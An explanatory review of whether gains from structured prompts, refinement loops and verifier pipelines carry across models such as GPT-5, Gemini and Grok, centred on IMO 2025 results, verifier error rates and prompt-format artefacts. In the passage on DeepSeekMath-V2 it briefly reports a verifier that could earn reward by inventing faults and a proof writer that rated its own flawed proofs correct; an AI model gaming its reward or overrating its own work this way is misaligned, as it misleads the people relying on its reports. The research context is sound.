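# Structured Prompting and Iterative Refinement: Do the Gains Carry Across Frontier Language Models?

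## What does it mean for a gain to carry across models?

Structured prompting and iterative refinement are ways of getting better answers from a large language model without retraining it. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. A researcher can instruct such a model to set out its solution in fixed steps, return an answer to it for correction, or have several copies of it check one another's work. All of these can raise the model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking them. But researchers demonstrate the gain only on the models they test, and people who adopt the method later often use a different one. The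 question of transfer is whether the gain also appears on that model.

### One model, many scores

A model call, the smallest unit of use, takes in one text and returns another. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each input must contain everything the model should take into account. The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the prompts, tools, memory and control program around the model. It determines what goes into each call and what happens to the output. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across 18 models, say a scaffold can include a command line, rules for trimming overlong text, guidance documents for particular kinds of task, votes over several answers, and steps in which the model criticises its own work. A benchmark score always measures a model inside some scaffold, even if the scaffold is only the line "Answer the following question".

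Sometimes the same model does better in one scaffold than in another for trivial reasons. In its guidelines for testers, METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, classified the causes of failure. "Spurious" failures have nothing to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly any task. For example, the control program may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may submit an answer unchecked with most of its token budget unused. (Tokens are the word pieces that models read and write, and the budget is how many of them a task may use.) "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR also described tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. A model that checks every step, for instance, may run out of tokens before it finishes. METR offered these categories as informed guesswork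 and had not confirmed by experiment that failures cluster this way, though the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of industry practice, makes much the same distinction between poor prompting and fundamental limits.

The distinction partly explains why a gain might not transfer. Models have different faults, and an instruction to check the answer before submitting it corrects only one of them. A model that already checks its answers will only use more tokens.

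### Elicitation and its gap

Capability elicitation means varying prompts, scaffolds, budgets or training to find out how well a model can perform. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, treats elicitation as an experiment that can go wrong in two ways. Testers who put in too little effort miss abilities that the model has, while testers who adjust prompts while looking at the test questions may end up with prompts that fit only those questions. The guide therefore recommends tuning on one part of the questions (70 to 80% as a starting point) and reporting results only on questions that nobody looked at during tuning.

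The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's reported test score and the score the same model reaches with better elicitation. Nobody observes the model's true ceiling, so a measured gap of 15 points means the reported score is at least 15 points below it, if the measurement is sound. Gringras and Salahshoor write in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Starace (2026) points out in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that when two teams test different models, each in its own best scaffold, part of the difference between the scores comes from the scaffolds.

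In an early experiment, METR (2024) ran a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, first in a bare scaffold and then in richer ones. The last of these generated eight candidate actions at each step and took the one that a trained scoring model rated highest. The success rate rose from 30±6% to 38±6%, a gain of 8 percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or about 27% in relative terms. The ±6 marks a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if the experiment were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. METR did not find the gain statistically significant, so chance could account for it. Two scaffolds that METR adapted from other developers did noticeably worse than its own bare one on the same model, so a more elaborate scaffold does not guarantee a better result.

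### Three families of method, one problem

A snail at the bottom of a 12-metre well climbs 5 metres each day and slips back 3 metres each night. It gets out on day 5, because it is at 8 metres after four days and nights, and the next climb takes it over the top before it can slip. The tempting answer, day 6, comes from dividing 12 metres by the net gain of 2 metres a day.

A structured prompt fixes the steps, rules or format of the solution in advance. Here it might read: "For each day, write down the height after the climb and then the height after the slip. Stop at the first height of 12 or more." In a single call the model writes 5, 2, 7, 4, 9, 6, 11, 8, 13 and stops on day 5. Whoever wrote the prompt had already done some of the solving by recognizing that the height must be checked before each slip.

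A refinement loop gives the model a chance to correct a wrong first answer. The first call returns "day 6". A second call gives the model the problem and that answer and asks for criticism, and the model may point out that a snail already out of the well does not slip. A third call gives the model everything so far and returns "day 5". Criticism that the model produces without access to the true answer is self-feedback. If the control program instead looks up the answer key and reports that "day 6" is wrong, the model is getting oracle feedback. Oracle feedback also determines when to stop revising, which makes it much more helpful.

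Multi-agent checking spreads the work over several calls in different roles, or over several models. One call proposes "day 6", and another acts as the verifier, which judges proposed solutions. The verifier is prompted to simulate the climb day by day and reject any answer that doesn't match. Alternatively, five calls solve the problem separately and the system uses the majority answer, which helps only if most of the calls avoid the trap. In practice the families overlap. The verifier's instructions are a structured prompt, and sending a rejected answer back to the solver starts a refinement loop.

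They also differ in how much compute they use, which affects what a gain means. The loop above made three calls, so the natural baseline to compare it with is arguably the best of three answers rather than one plain answer. This is an instance of best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping one, chosen by a vote, by a model or by checking against the true answer.

### From chain-of-thought to compute equivalents

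The modern history of these methods begins with chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the models then wrote out steps of their own. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Refinement loops followed in 2023. *Self-Refine* (2023) used one model with separate prompts for the first attempt, the feedback and the revision, and repeated the last two steps until a stopping condition was met. Reflexion, from the same year, told GPT-4 the outcome of its previous attempt, asked it to reflect on what it could have done better, and added the reflection to the prompt for the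 next attempt. By the end of 2023 there were enough such techniques that Davidson, Denain and colleagues looked for a common unit for comparing them in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

They measure gains in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and p* with an enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved a 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Since both versions had trained on the same amount of text, Davidson and colleagues put the gain at about 9. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. These enhancements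 can also increase the computation needed to use the model. Chain-of-thought takes up to 10 times as much computation per answer, and having a verifier rate 100 candidate solutions takes about 200 times as much as producing a single answer.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and calculated the figures from results in other papers, whose benchmarks may have favored the technique. A high ratio can also mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. The ratio is defined relative to a family of models, and they calculated it at the scale used in the paper that introduced each technique. When they repeated the calculation for chain-of-thought on more recent models, they found smaller gains. So "worth a ninefold increase in compute" describes chain-of-thought on PaLM, and it would be a mistake to apply the number to another model without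 measuring again. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites improvements equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute, but also calls current methods "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

### Four grades of transfer

Transfer is the reappearance on one model of a gain found on another. The word covers claims of quite different strength:

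1. Same sign: the scaffold raises the score of every model.
2. Similar size: it raises every score by about the same amount.
3. Same ranking: the models finish in the same order with the scaffold as without it.
4. Untuned use: a scaffold that someone adjusted to suit one model works on another with no further adjustment.

When gains are similar in size across models, they also have the same sign, and the models keep their ranking unless two were nearly tied. A stable ranking alone shows much less, because models that start far apart can keep their order even if one of them loses 5 points. Gains can also share a sign but differ in size, so a pipeline that raises the scores of three rival models on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad may raise them by very different amounts.

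Untuned use is a separate matter because it concerns how the scaffold was developed. Researchers who tune a scaffold for each model may find the same gain on every model without learning whether one fixed version would have produced it. METR, by contrast, put most of its effort into agents built on GPT-4 and largely reused the same techniques on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It warned that equal effort on the older model might have narrowed the gap between the two.

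Both designs are valid. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to hold the prompt constant when measuring how that prompt performs, and to look for whatever suits each model when measuring what the model can do. For leaderboards, Gundlach and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the scaffold that people will actually use or, to find the maximum, running several and taking the best result. Using a result from one design to answer the other question is a mistake.

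### Adding up a score

There is a simple way of writing all this down:

score = model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

The model effect is what the model scores in the baseline condition. The scaffold effect is the average gain over all the models tested. The interaction is whatever remains, the part that depends on the particular pairing. Here is an invented example with three models, scores in per cent:

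| Model | Baseline | With scaffold | Gain | Baseline plus average gain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | +20 | 45.7 | +14.3 |
| B | 70 | 72 | +2 | 75.7 | −3.7 |
| C | 50 | 45 | −5 | 55.7 | −10.7 |

The average gain is 17 divided by 3, or 5.7 points, and a paper could truthfully report that the scaffold "improves performance by 5.7 points on average across three models". But no model gained close to 5.7 points, and C lost 5. The changes differ in both sign and size. The ranking also changes from B, C, A to B, A, C, which a reader who checked only first place would miss. To judge untuned use, we also need to know how the scaffold was developed. If its designer built it on A, the gain barely carried over to B and did not carry over to C.

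The average also depends on which models are included. Without A, it becomes −1.5. The interaction should therefore be measured separately, as Starace does by testing for it directly. For the same reason, Gundlach and colleagues separate scaffolds that improve nearly every model from those that help some and hurt others. They speculate that one source of interaction may be that a company can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust each to the other.

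Whether two gains in a table like this are of similar size depends on the scale. B began at 70 and had only 30 points left to gain, while A had 60. Gundlach and colleagues therefore convert scores to log-odds, where the odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A rise from 40 to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and a rise from 90 to 95% multiplies them by 2.1. The first gain is twice the second in points but smaller in odds.

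The other complication is noise. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points, so C's loss of 5 and B's gain of 2 could both be due to chance. That interval accounts for chance in which questions were chosen, so a claim about those 100 questions alone can have a narrower one. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the larger population. An interaction, the difference between two gains, is harder to estimate than a single gain because it combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the interval around the 18-point difference between A's gain and B's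 is about ±18.5 points on 100 questions. Asking both models the same questions under both conditions usually narrows the interval, as do repeated attempts. Even so, a study can have plenty of questions to show that a scaffold helped one model but far too few to show that it helped another model less.

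## How did one pipeline lift three rival models at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly world championship for school students, with six problems worth 7 points each. Only a complete proof earns full marks. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that draws on newly held competitions, tested six leading models on the 2025 problems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5, earned 16 points out of 42, three short of a bronze medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) ran GPT-5 and two of the others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4, inside a refinement loop. With each model, the loop produced proofs of five of the six problems, which is gold-medal level. On its face, this is a very clear case of transfer, since one scaffold brought the models of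 three rival companies to the same high score.

### From first draft to accepted proof

A single model plays every part in the loop, under different prompts and without web search, code or other tools. The loop has six steps:

1. Drafting. The solver prompt tells the model that rigor comes first and that a right answer from flawed reasoning counts as a failure. If the model cannot finish, it must not guess or hide gaps. It should present only partial results that it can prove, such as a key lemma.
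2. Self-improvement. The model gets its own draft back and tries to improve it.
3. Bug report. The verifier prompt casts the model as an IMO grader and forbids it to repair anything. It checks the proof line by line and sorts each problem it finds into one of two classes, critical errors and justification gaps.
4. Review of the report. In this optional step the model goes through the complaints and deletes the mistaken ones.
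5. Correction. The model revises the proof in light of the report, and the loop returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding, much as an author does after a bad referee report.
6. Acceptance or rejection. The loop accepts a proof only if the verifier passes it five times out of five. It rejects a proof whose critical errors or major gaps persist from round to round.

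A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. The verifier prompt gives the example of inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. After finding such an error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, like swapping a limit and an integral without saying why that is allowed. The verifier assumes the conclusion of such a step is true and keeps checking. This distinction helps the solver more than a bare "wrong" would, because it shows whether the proof needs a new idea or a more complete argument.

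Huang and Yang think step 2 helps partly because it gives the model more tokens for reasoning. The solver prompt already tells the model to review its work before answering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one call, and even a trivial fact can take a few thousand to prove. Its first drafts nearly always used almost all of them, and the drafts that Huang and Yang sampled were poor. A second call gives the model its draft and another 32,768 tokens, so it can continue from where it ran out. Huang and Yang consistently saw better proofs after this step, though they did not measure the improvement. They assume that Grok-4 and GPT-5 have similar limits, which users cannot set as precisely.

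Later work offers some support for this view. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that often recognized the flaws in its own proof but had too few tokens left to fix them within its 128,000-token limit. When they let it revise up to seven times, its average score on 31 hard olympiad problems rose substantially, as judged by their own verifier. Neither team separated the effect of the extra tokens from that of the self-criticism that came with them. If the token budget is what matters, a model with a much larger budget should gain less from step 2, which would be fairly easy to test.

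### Five of six, or 85.7%?

The baselines come from MathArena and are much stronger than a single attempt. For each problem, the model wrote 32 proofs and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, and human graders marked only the winner. Balunovic and colleagues did this four times per problem and averaged the marks. One of the graders, after looking through some of the unselected proofs, estimated that scores without the tournament would have been below 10%.

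| Model | Best of 32, as Huang and Yang cite it | In points out of 42 | Solved with the pipeline | Gain, if five proofs earn 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16.0 | 5 of 6 | +19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13.3 | 5 of 6 | +21.7 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 9.0 | 5 of 6 | +26.0 |

Grok-4's baseline score is uncertain. Huang and Yang took 21.4% from MathArena's website, but Balunovic and colleagues list the model at 5.0 points, or 11.9%. From that lower baseline, its gain would be 30 points.

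Huang and Yang report the pipeline's own score as "≈ 85.7%" without explanation, but five of six problems is 83.3%, the figure Shao and colleagues give for the same five problems. The difference most likely comes from the points scale. Five perfect proofs earn 35 of 42 points, also 83.3%; Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported 35 points for those two companies' own systems. One more point for partial progress on Problem 6 would make 36, or 85.7%. *SciAgent* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system, reports this total from five full solutions and part of the sixth. Still, 83.3% is the safer figure for the pipeline, because Huang and Yang list no points for any problem, and a strict grader might have given nothing for the attempt on Problem 6 that they discuss, which contains a trivial upper bound and a failed proof that the bound is the best possible.

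MathArena also tested the pipeline itself, running Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 human participants, while the baseline scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd. Huang and Yang describe the baseline as the base model alone, but Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that it was again the best of 32. Two graders wrote a marking scheme for each problem and reviewed each other's decisions. This is better evidence than the IMO result because outsiders did the grading and the problems were new to everyone, but it covers only one of the three models.

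### What five clean checks are worth

Huang and Yang report, from long use rather than measurement, that their verifier seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags gaps no mathematician would mind. They also say that running it a few more times would very likely catch an error it had missed, which is the reason for the five checks. Some invented numbers show how much repeated checking could help.

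Suppose 200 of 1,000 draft proofs are correct, and a single check passes 90% of the correct drafts and 20% of the wrong ones. One check accepts 180 correct drafts and 160 wrong ones, so only 53% of the accepted drafts are correct. Now suppose a draft must pass five checks, and the checks are independent. A correct draft passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, about 59%, and a wrong one with probability 0.2⁵, about 0.03%. On average, the five checks accept 118 correct drafts and 0.26 wrong ones. More than 99% of the accepted drafts are then correct, but the checks also reject 82 correct drafts.

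This result depends almost entirely on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that 80 of the 800 wrong drafts contain an error that the verifier misses on every check. The other 720 pass a check one time in nine, so a single check still lets through 160 wrong drafts.

| Clean checks required | Right drafts kept | Accepted drafts that are right, independent checks | Accepted drafts that are right, with the blind spot |
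|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 81% | 84% | 65% |
| 5 | 59% | over 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 35% | over 99% | 47% |

With the blind spot, going from two checks to ten raises the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Two checks remove almost all the errors the verifier can detect, and each further check rejects some right drafts while the 80 bad ones stay. Refinement adds to the problem because the solver repairs only what the verifier flags. The share of right drafts at the start also matters. If only one draft in 1,000 is right, as may happen on a very hard problem, about a third of the accepted proofs are wrong even after five independent checks.

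On harder problems, the pipeline's results look much more like the last column. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced IMO-ProofBench, a set of proof problems marked by human experts, and ran Huang and Yang's pipeline on its 30 advanced problems. According to the summary in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, returned a proof that had passed all five checks for 28 of the 30 problems. The experts gave its proofs 24% of the marks, equivalent to about seven complete proofs, so roughly three quarters of what the verifier had approved was not a full solution, and most of it was completely wrong.

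Dang and colleagues traced one such failure to the prompts. In their own run, the pipeline accepted a "solution" that included a statement that it was incomplete and two proven partial results. They gave it to the verifier 20 more times, and it passed six times. When they deleted the statement, it passed none of 20 times. They conclude that the statement led the verifier to check whether the partial results were true instead of whether they answered the original question. The solver prompt requires such a statement when a proof is incomplete, so two sensible instructions together allowed an incomplete proof to pass. If the checks were independent, a solution with a pass rate of six in 20 would pass five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts. But the pipeline, as Luong and colleagues ran it, repeats its loop up to 100 times per problem, which gives a bad proof many opportunities to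 pass.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, report the kind of error rates missing from Huang and Yang's work, though for a different verifier. They collected 300 proofs and had three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model judge each one eight times. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct. The general-release version gave eight clean verdicts out of eight to 31.6% of the wrong proofs. If the checks were independent, each would have to pass a wrong proof 87% of the time to produce that figure. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so these rates would not hold for ordinary drafts. When they required eight clean verdicts from each of two specially trained versions, the share of wrong proofs accepted fell to 1.1%, but the share of correct proofs rejected rose to 81.3%. They consider this worthwhile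 during a search, because a rejected proof can still be refined, while accepting a wrong one ends work on that problem. One proof with a false symmetry argument still got a perfect verdict from every check by all three versions.

### How strong is the transfer claim?

The study best supports two of the four grades of transfer, "same sign" and "untuned use." All three scores rose by a lot. Huang and Yang first tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, then added Grok-4 and GPT-5 in a later version of the paper, which prints one pair of prompts for all three. They mention changing only the settings that each company exposes, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. This is good evidence that a loop developed on one model can work on others as it stands.

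The three models started at different scores and finished level, so their gains differed in size. The tie doesn't show whether their ranking survived, and it may reflect the exam more than the loop. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that solving the easier problems was nothing new for AI systems, and that failing on the one "brutal" problem rules out only extremely rapid progress. Google's and OpenAI's own systems, *SciAgent* and DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five. On a test like that, any sufficiently good system scores five. With only six problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate on similar problems anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

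The pipeline used far more compute than the baseline. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure an unstated number of times for each problem, in parallel or in series, to obtain a correct solution. For the version that Luong and colleagues ran, Dang and colleagues estimate a maximum cost of $1,920 per question and a typical cost of about $372. MathArena's best-of-32 baseline for Gemini cost $108 for all six IMO problems, or $18 each. The two estimates concern different problems and dates, but a 20-fold difference between the typical cost and the baseline is too large to ignore. A fair test of the loop would give the baseline the same compute.

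In the first experiments, Gemini solved Problem 1 with a hint to use induction and Problem 2 with a hint to use analytic geometry. Huang and Yang later obtained both proofs by removing the hints and changing nothing else, though this took more computation. They reasonably infer that the hints only saved search time. This also means that whether a problem counts as "solved" depends on how long someone keeps running the loop, and the paper does not report how many runs failed before one succeeded.

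The grading differed as well. MathArena's human graders marked the baselines and gave partial credit, while Huang and Yang's main evidence is the full text of their proofs. A reply quoted in the July 2025 roundup *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, apparently from one of the two, says they had checked the solutions carefully themselves. By contrast, the IMO certified Google's result, and Google DeepMind (2025) states that its system worked within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions. The difference in grading is a smaller worry than the compute, because anyone can read Huang and Yang's proofs and look for mistakes.

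A further complication is that OpenAI released GPT-5 after the competition, so its training data may have included solutions. Huang and Yang reply that any such contamination would help the baseline equally. That doesn't quite follow, because a loop with hundreds of calls has more opportunities to bring out a partly memorized solution than 32 separate attempts do.

Finally, there is no ablation, meaning an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The same pipeline may well have helped the three models for different reasons. MathArena's graders found that many of Grok-4's first responses were extremely brief, often just a final answer, and the solver prompt's demand for a detailed proof might have fixed that on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite theorems that do not exist when it got stuck, the kind of error a verifier is meant to catch. In METR's terms,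 Grok-4's failure looks more spurious and Gemini's more real. Ablations on each model would be needed to tell which steps helped which model.

### Cheaper loops and trained verifiers

Dang and colleagues kept the idea of a solver and a grader and rebuilt the rest. They call it a "Cognitive Well" when repeated refinement settles on a wrong proof that both the solver and the grader accept. To escape, their pipeline picks out the unproven claims on which a stalled proof depends and sends each claim and its negation to fresh model calls that don't include the original problem. If one of those calls proves the negation, the solver can drop the hopeless approach and try another. The pipeline works on only about four solutions at a time and stops early when one gets three perfect grades in a row.

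On the advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, this pipeline scored 87.6% under the benchmark's automatic grader with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer off-the-shelf model, and cost about $9 a question. Part of that score comes from the better model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind the 24% result, human experts still gave the pipeline more than double that 24%, at a cost of roughly $40 a question.

Dang and colleagues also ran the kind of ablation that was missing in 2025. They removed the claim-testing stage and let the plain solver-and-grader loop use up to about 2.1 million tokens on every problem, as many as the full pipeline uses on its hardest one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain loop scored 34.3% and the full pipeline scored 55%, so the extra tokens alone did not produce the gain. A smaller experiment supports their explanation. Of 73 claims, the solver settled 30 in isolation but only 25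 when it also saw the original problem and two earlier attempts at it. The difference is slight, and they did not check whether any equally long text would have had the same effect.

Their evidence on transfer covers more problems than Huang and Yang's. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 23.8% to 85.7%, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.2% to 66.7%. These baselines are single calls, so the gains look larger than they would against a best-of-32 baseline. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent with separate parts for generating, verifying and revising proofs, scored even higher on this benchmark under expert grading, but it runs on an unreleased model at an undisclosed cost.

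Other teams have moved the loop into training. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could earn full reward by guessing the right score and inventing the faults, so they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check that the reported faults were real. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself. Next they trained a proof writer, using the verifier's scores as its reward. When it had to write and assess a proof in the same call, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore based about three quarters of its reward on the proof and one quarter on an accurate assessment of it. For the hardest problems, the finished model, DeepSeekMath-V2, starts by writing 64 proofs, checks each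 one 64 times, and refines the best for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians confirmed its five IMO proofs and gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American university competition where the best human scored 90. Dang and colleagues put the maximum cost of such a search at over $3,000 per problem.

The Nemotron system of Moshkov and colleagues follows a similar design and took part officially in the 2026 IMO. It scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its internal verifier had estimated a total of about 32, as did a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that marked the proofs afterwards. All the extra points were on Problems 3 and 6. The verifier and the other companies' models therefore overrated the same faulty proofs, which suggests that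 a second opinion from another company's model is not necessarily independent.

Meanwhile, the unaided models have improved. On the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 averaged 98% over four runs on the 2026 contest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. A proof-checking loop could still add a lot to Claude's 2026 score, but at most two percentage points to GPT-5.5's.

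## Do structured prompts alone raise scores on every model?

Structured prompts alone do not raise scores on every model. Huang and Yang's pipeline combined a detailed solver prompt with many rounds of revision, so we can't tell from its success how much the prompt would have achieved alone. In studies of single calls, with no loop, tools or second agent, the same prompt may raise one model's score by ten points or more, leave another's unchanged, and lower a third's by several points. The effect depends largely on what the model already does without being told.

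### What a prompt can supply

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it must answer immediately, it has to solve the whole problem within that limit. Writing out the steps spreads the work over many tokens and lets the model reread earlier results when it needs them. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending computation beyond the model's layers and reports large gains from chain-of-thought prompting on tasks such as symbolic manipulation.

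Asking a model to reason before answering keeps it from committing to an answer too early. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of this early commitment. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink, which is two-thirds water, and 15 liters of pineapple drink, which is three-fifths water, and spills a liter of the orange drink while mixing them. The remaining orange drink contains 6 liters of water and the pineapple drink contains 9, so the mixture contains 15. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, given only the problem, began its reply with "16 liters". It then calculated 15, subtracted the spilled liter a second time, and went back to 16.

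A prompt can also set the order of the steps, as in the snail example, or forbid errors its author has seen before. It can specify the answer's format so that the grading program can find the answer, which can raise a score even when the solutions are no better.

### The same solutions at 3% and 87%

Pushkin and colleagues gave three small open-weight models the word problems of GSM8K, preceded by up to 16 worked examples. The examples ended in the benchmark's own format, four hash marks and then the answer. One grading method searched for that pattern, while the other asked the model to state its final number. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

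| Worked examples in the prompt | Score when the grader searches for the pattern | Score when the model states its number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

Both scores in each row come from the same solutions. With one example, 96.5% of the replies lacked a valid answer in the expected format. A researcher who used only the first method would conclude that 15 more examples add 78 points, when the model solved slightly fewer problems. That rise is a formatting gain, in which the grader can read more of the answers, rather than a reasoning gain, in which more of the solutions are right. Regrading the same outputs with a different rule for extracting answers is an easy way to tell the two apart.

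Prompts that produce long outputs are especially prone to this problem. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested a prompt that has the model write and solve related practice questions before the real one. Their program took the last answer in the output. When they took the first answer instead, which often belonged to a practice question, the prompt's measured accuracy changed by more than 30 points. No other prompt's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

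An answer format can also change how consistent a model is. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of 198 PhD-level science questions 100 times, then removed the line that told the model how to word its answer. When a question counted as solved only if all 100 attempts were right, removing the line lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 12.1. When a bare majority was enough, removing it made no significant difference. The line may have made the models fail less often on questions they could already answer, or it may have made their answers easier to read. The experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

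Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer" with "I order you to answer". On individual questions, the choice moved GPT-4o's success rate by more than 60 points in either direction. These differences cancelled out over the whole benchmark, which is a good reason to distrust a prompt tested on only a handful of problems.

### The Prompting Inversion

In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) argues that a prompt that helps one generation of models can harm the next, and calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion".

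Khan compared three prompts on GSM8K, with one call per question. The first was the bare problem. The second added "Let's think step-by-step" and asked for the reasoning before the answer. The third, called Sculpting, cast the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" with four rules: use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show all the arithmetic, and put "Final Answer:" before the result. The scores are in per cent:

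| Model | Questions | Bare problem | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

Khan argues that the rules prevented mistakes in GPT-4o but caused them in GPT-5. In one problem, a host has invited 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't show up. The answer is 12 bags, but with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got 9. The rule against outside knowledge prevented this error. But the same rule led GPT-5 to take ordinary English too literally. Told that a lemonade stand sold 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 "at the same price" on Tuesday, it said the price was ambiguous and gave no total.

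The evidence that Sculpting does worse than the step-by-step prompt on GPT-5 is much stronger than the evidence that it does better on GPT-4o. On GPT-5, Sculpting made 79 errors and the step-by-step prompt made 48. The difference is 2.4 points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On GPT-4o, Sculpting got four more questions right. Even if it missed none of the questions that the step-by-step prompt got right, a four-to-zero split would happen by chance one time in eight.

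The four worked examples for GPT-4o add little, since only the gift-bag problem clearly fits the explanation. In two others, both prompts led to the right answer. The fourth gives 18 as the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, under a rule that does not generate those numbers. The answer marked wrong, 17, continues the sequence properly.

Some of Sculpting's gains of 7 and 9 points over the bare problem could also come from easier grading. Khan's grading program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only Sculpting requests, and sometimes had to fall back on the last number in the reply. Khan notes that this fallback would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Khan attributed none of GPT-4o's errors with the step-by-step prompt to the program misreading an answer, but the paper has no such breakdown for the bare problem. It is also unclear which model "GPT-5" was, because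 the version Khan lists is dated October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. When GPT-5 was given a list of rules, it lost the benefit of thinking step by step and scored about the same as when it was given only the problem. On the older models, there is only weak evidence that those rules helped more than a plain request to think step by step.

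### One prompt on four commercial models

Khan tested three models, all from OpenAI. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tests a standardized prompt on models from three companies. Its benchmark, FACTS Grounding, checks whether a long answer is based only on a supplied document, so it measures how well a model sticks to its source more than how well it reasons. Three models judge each answer, and the score is the average of their verdicts.

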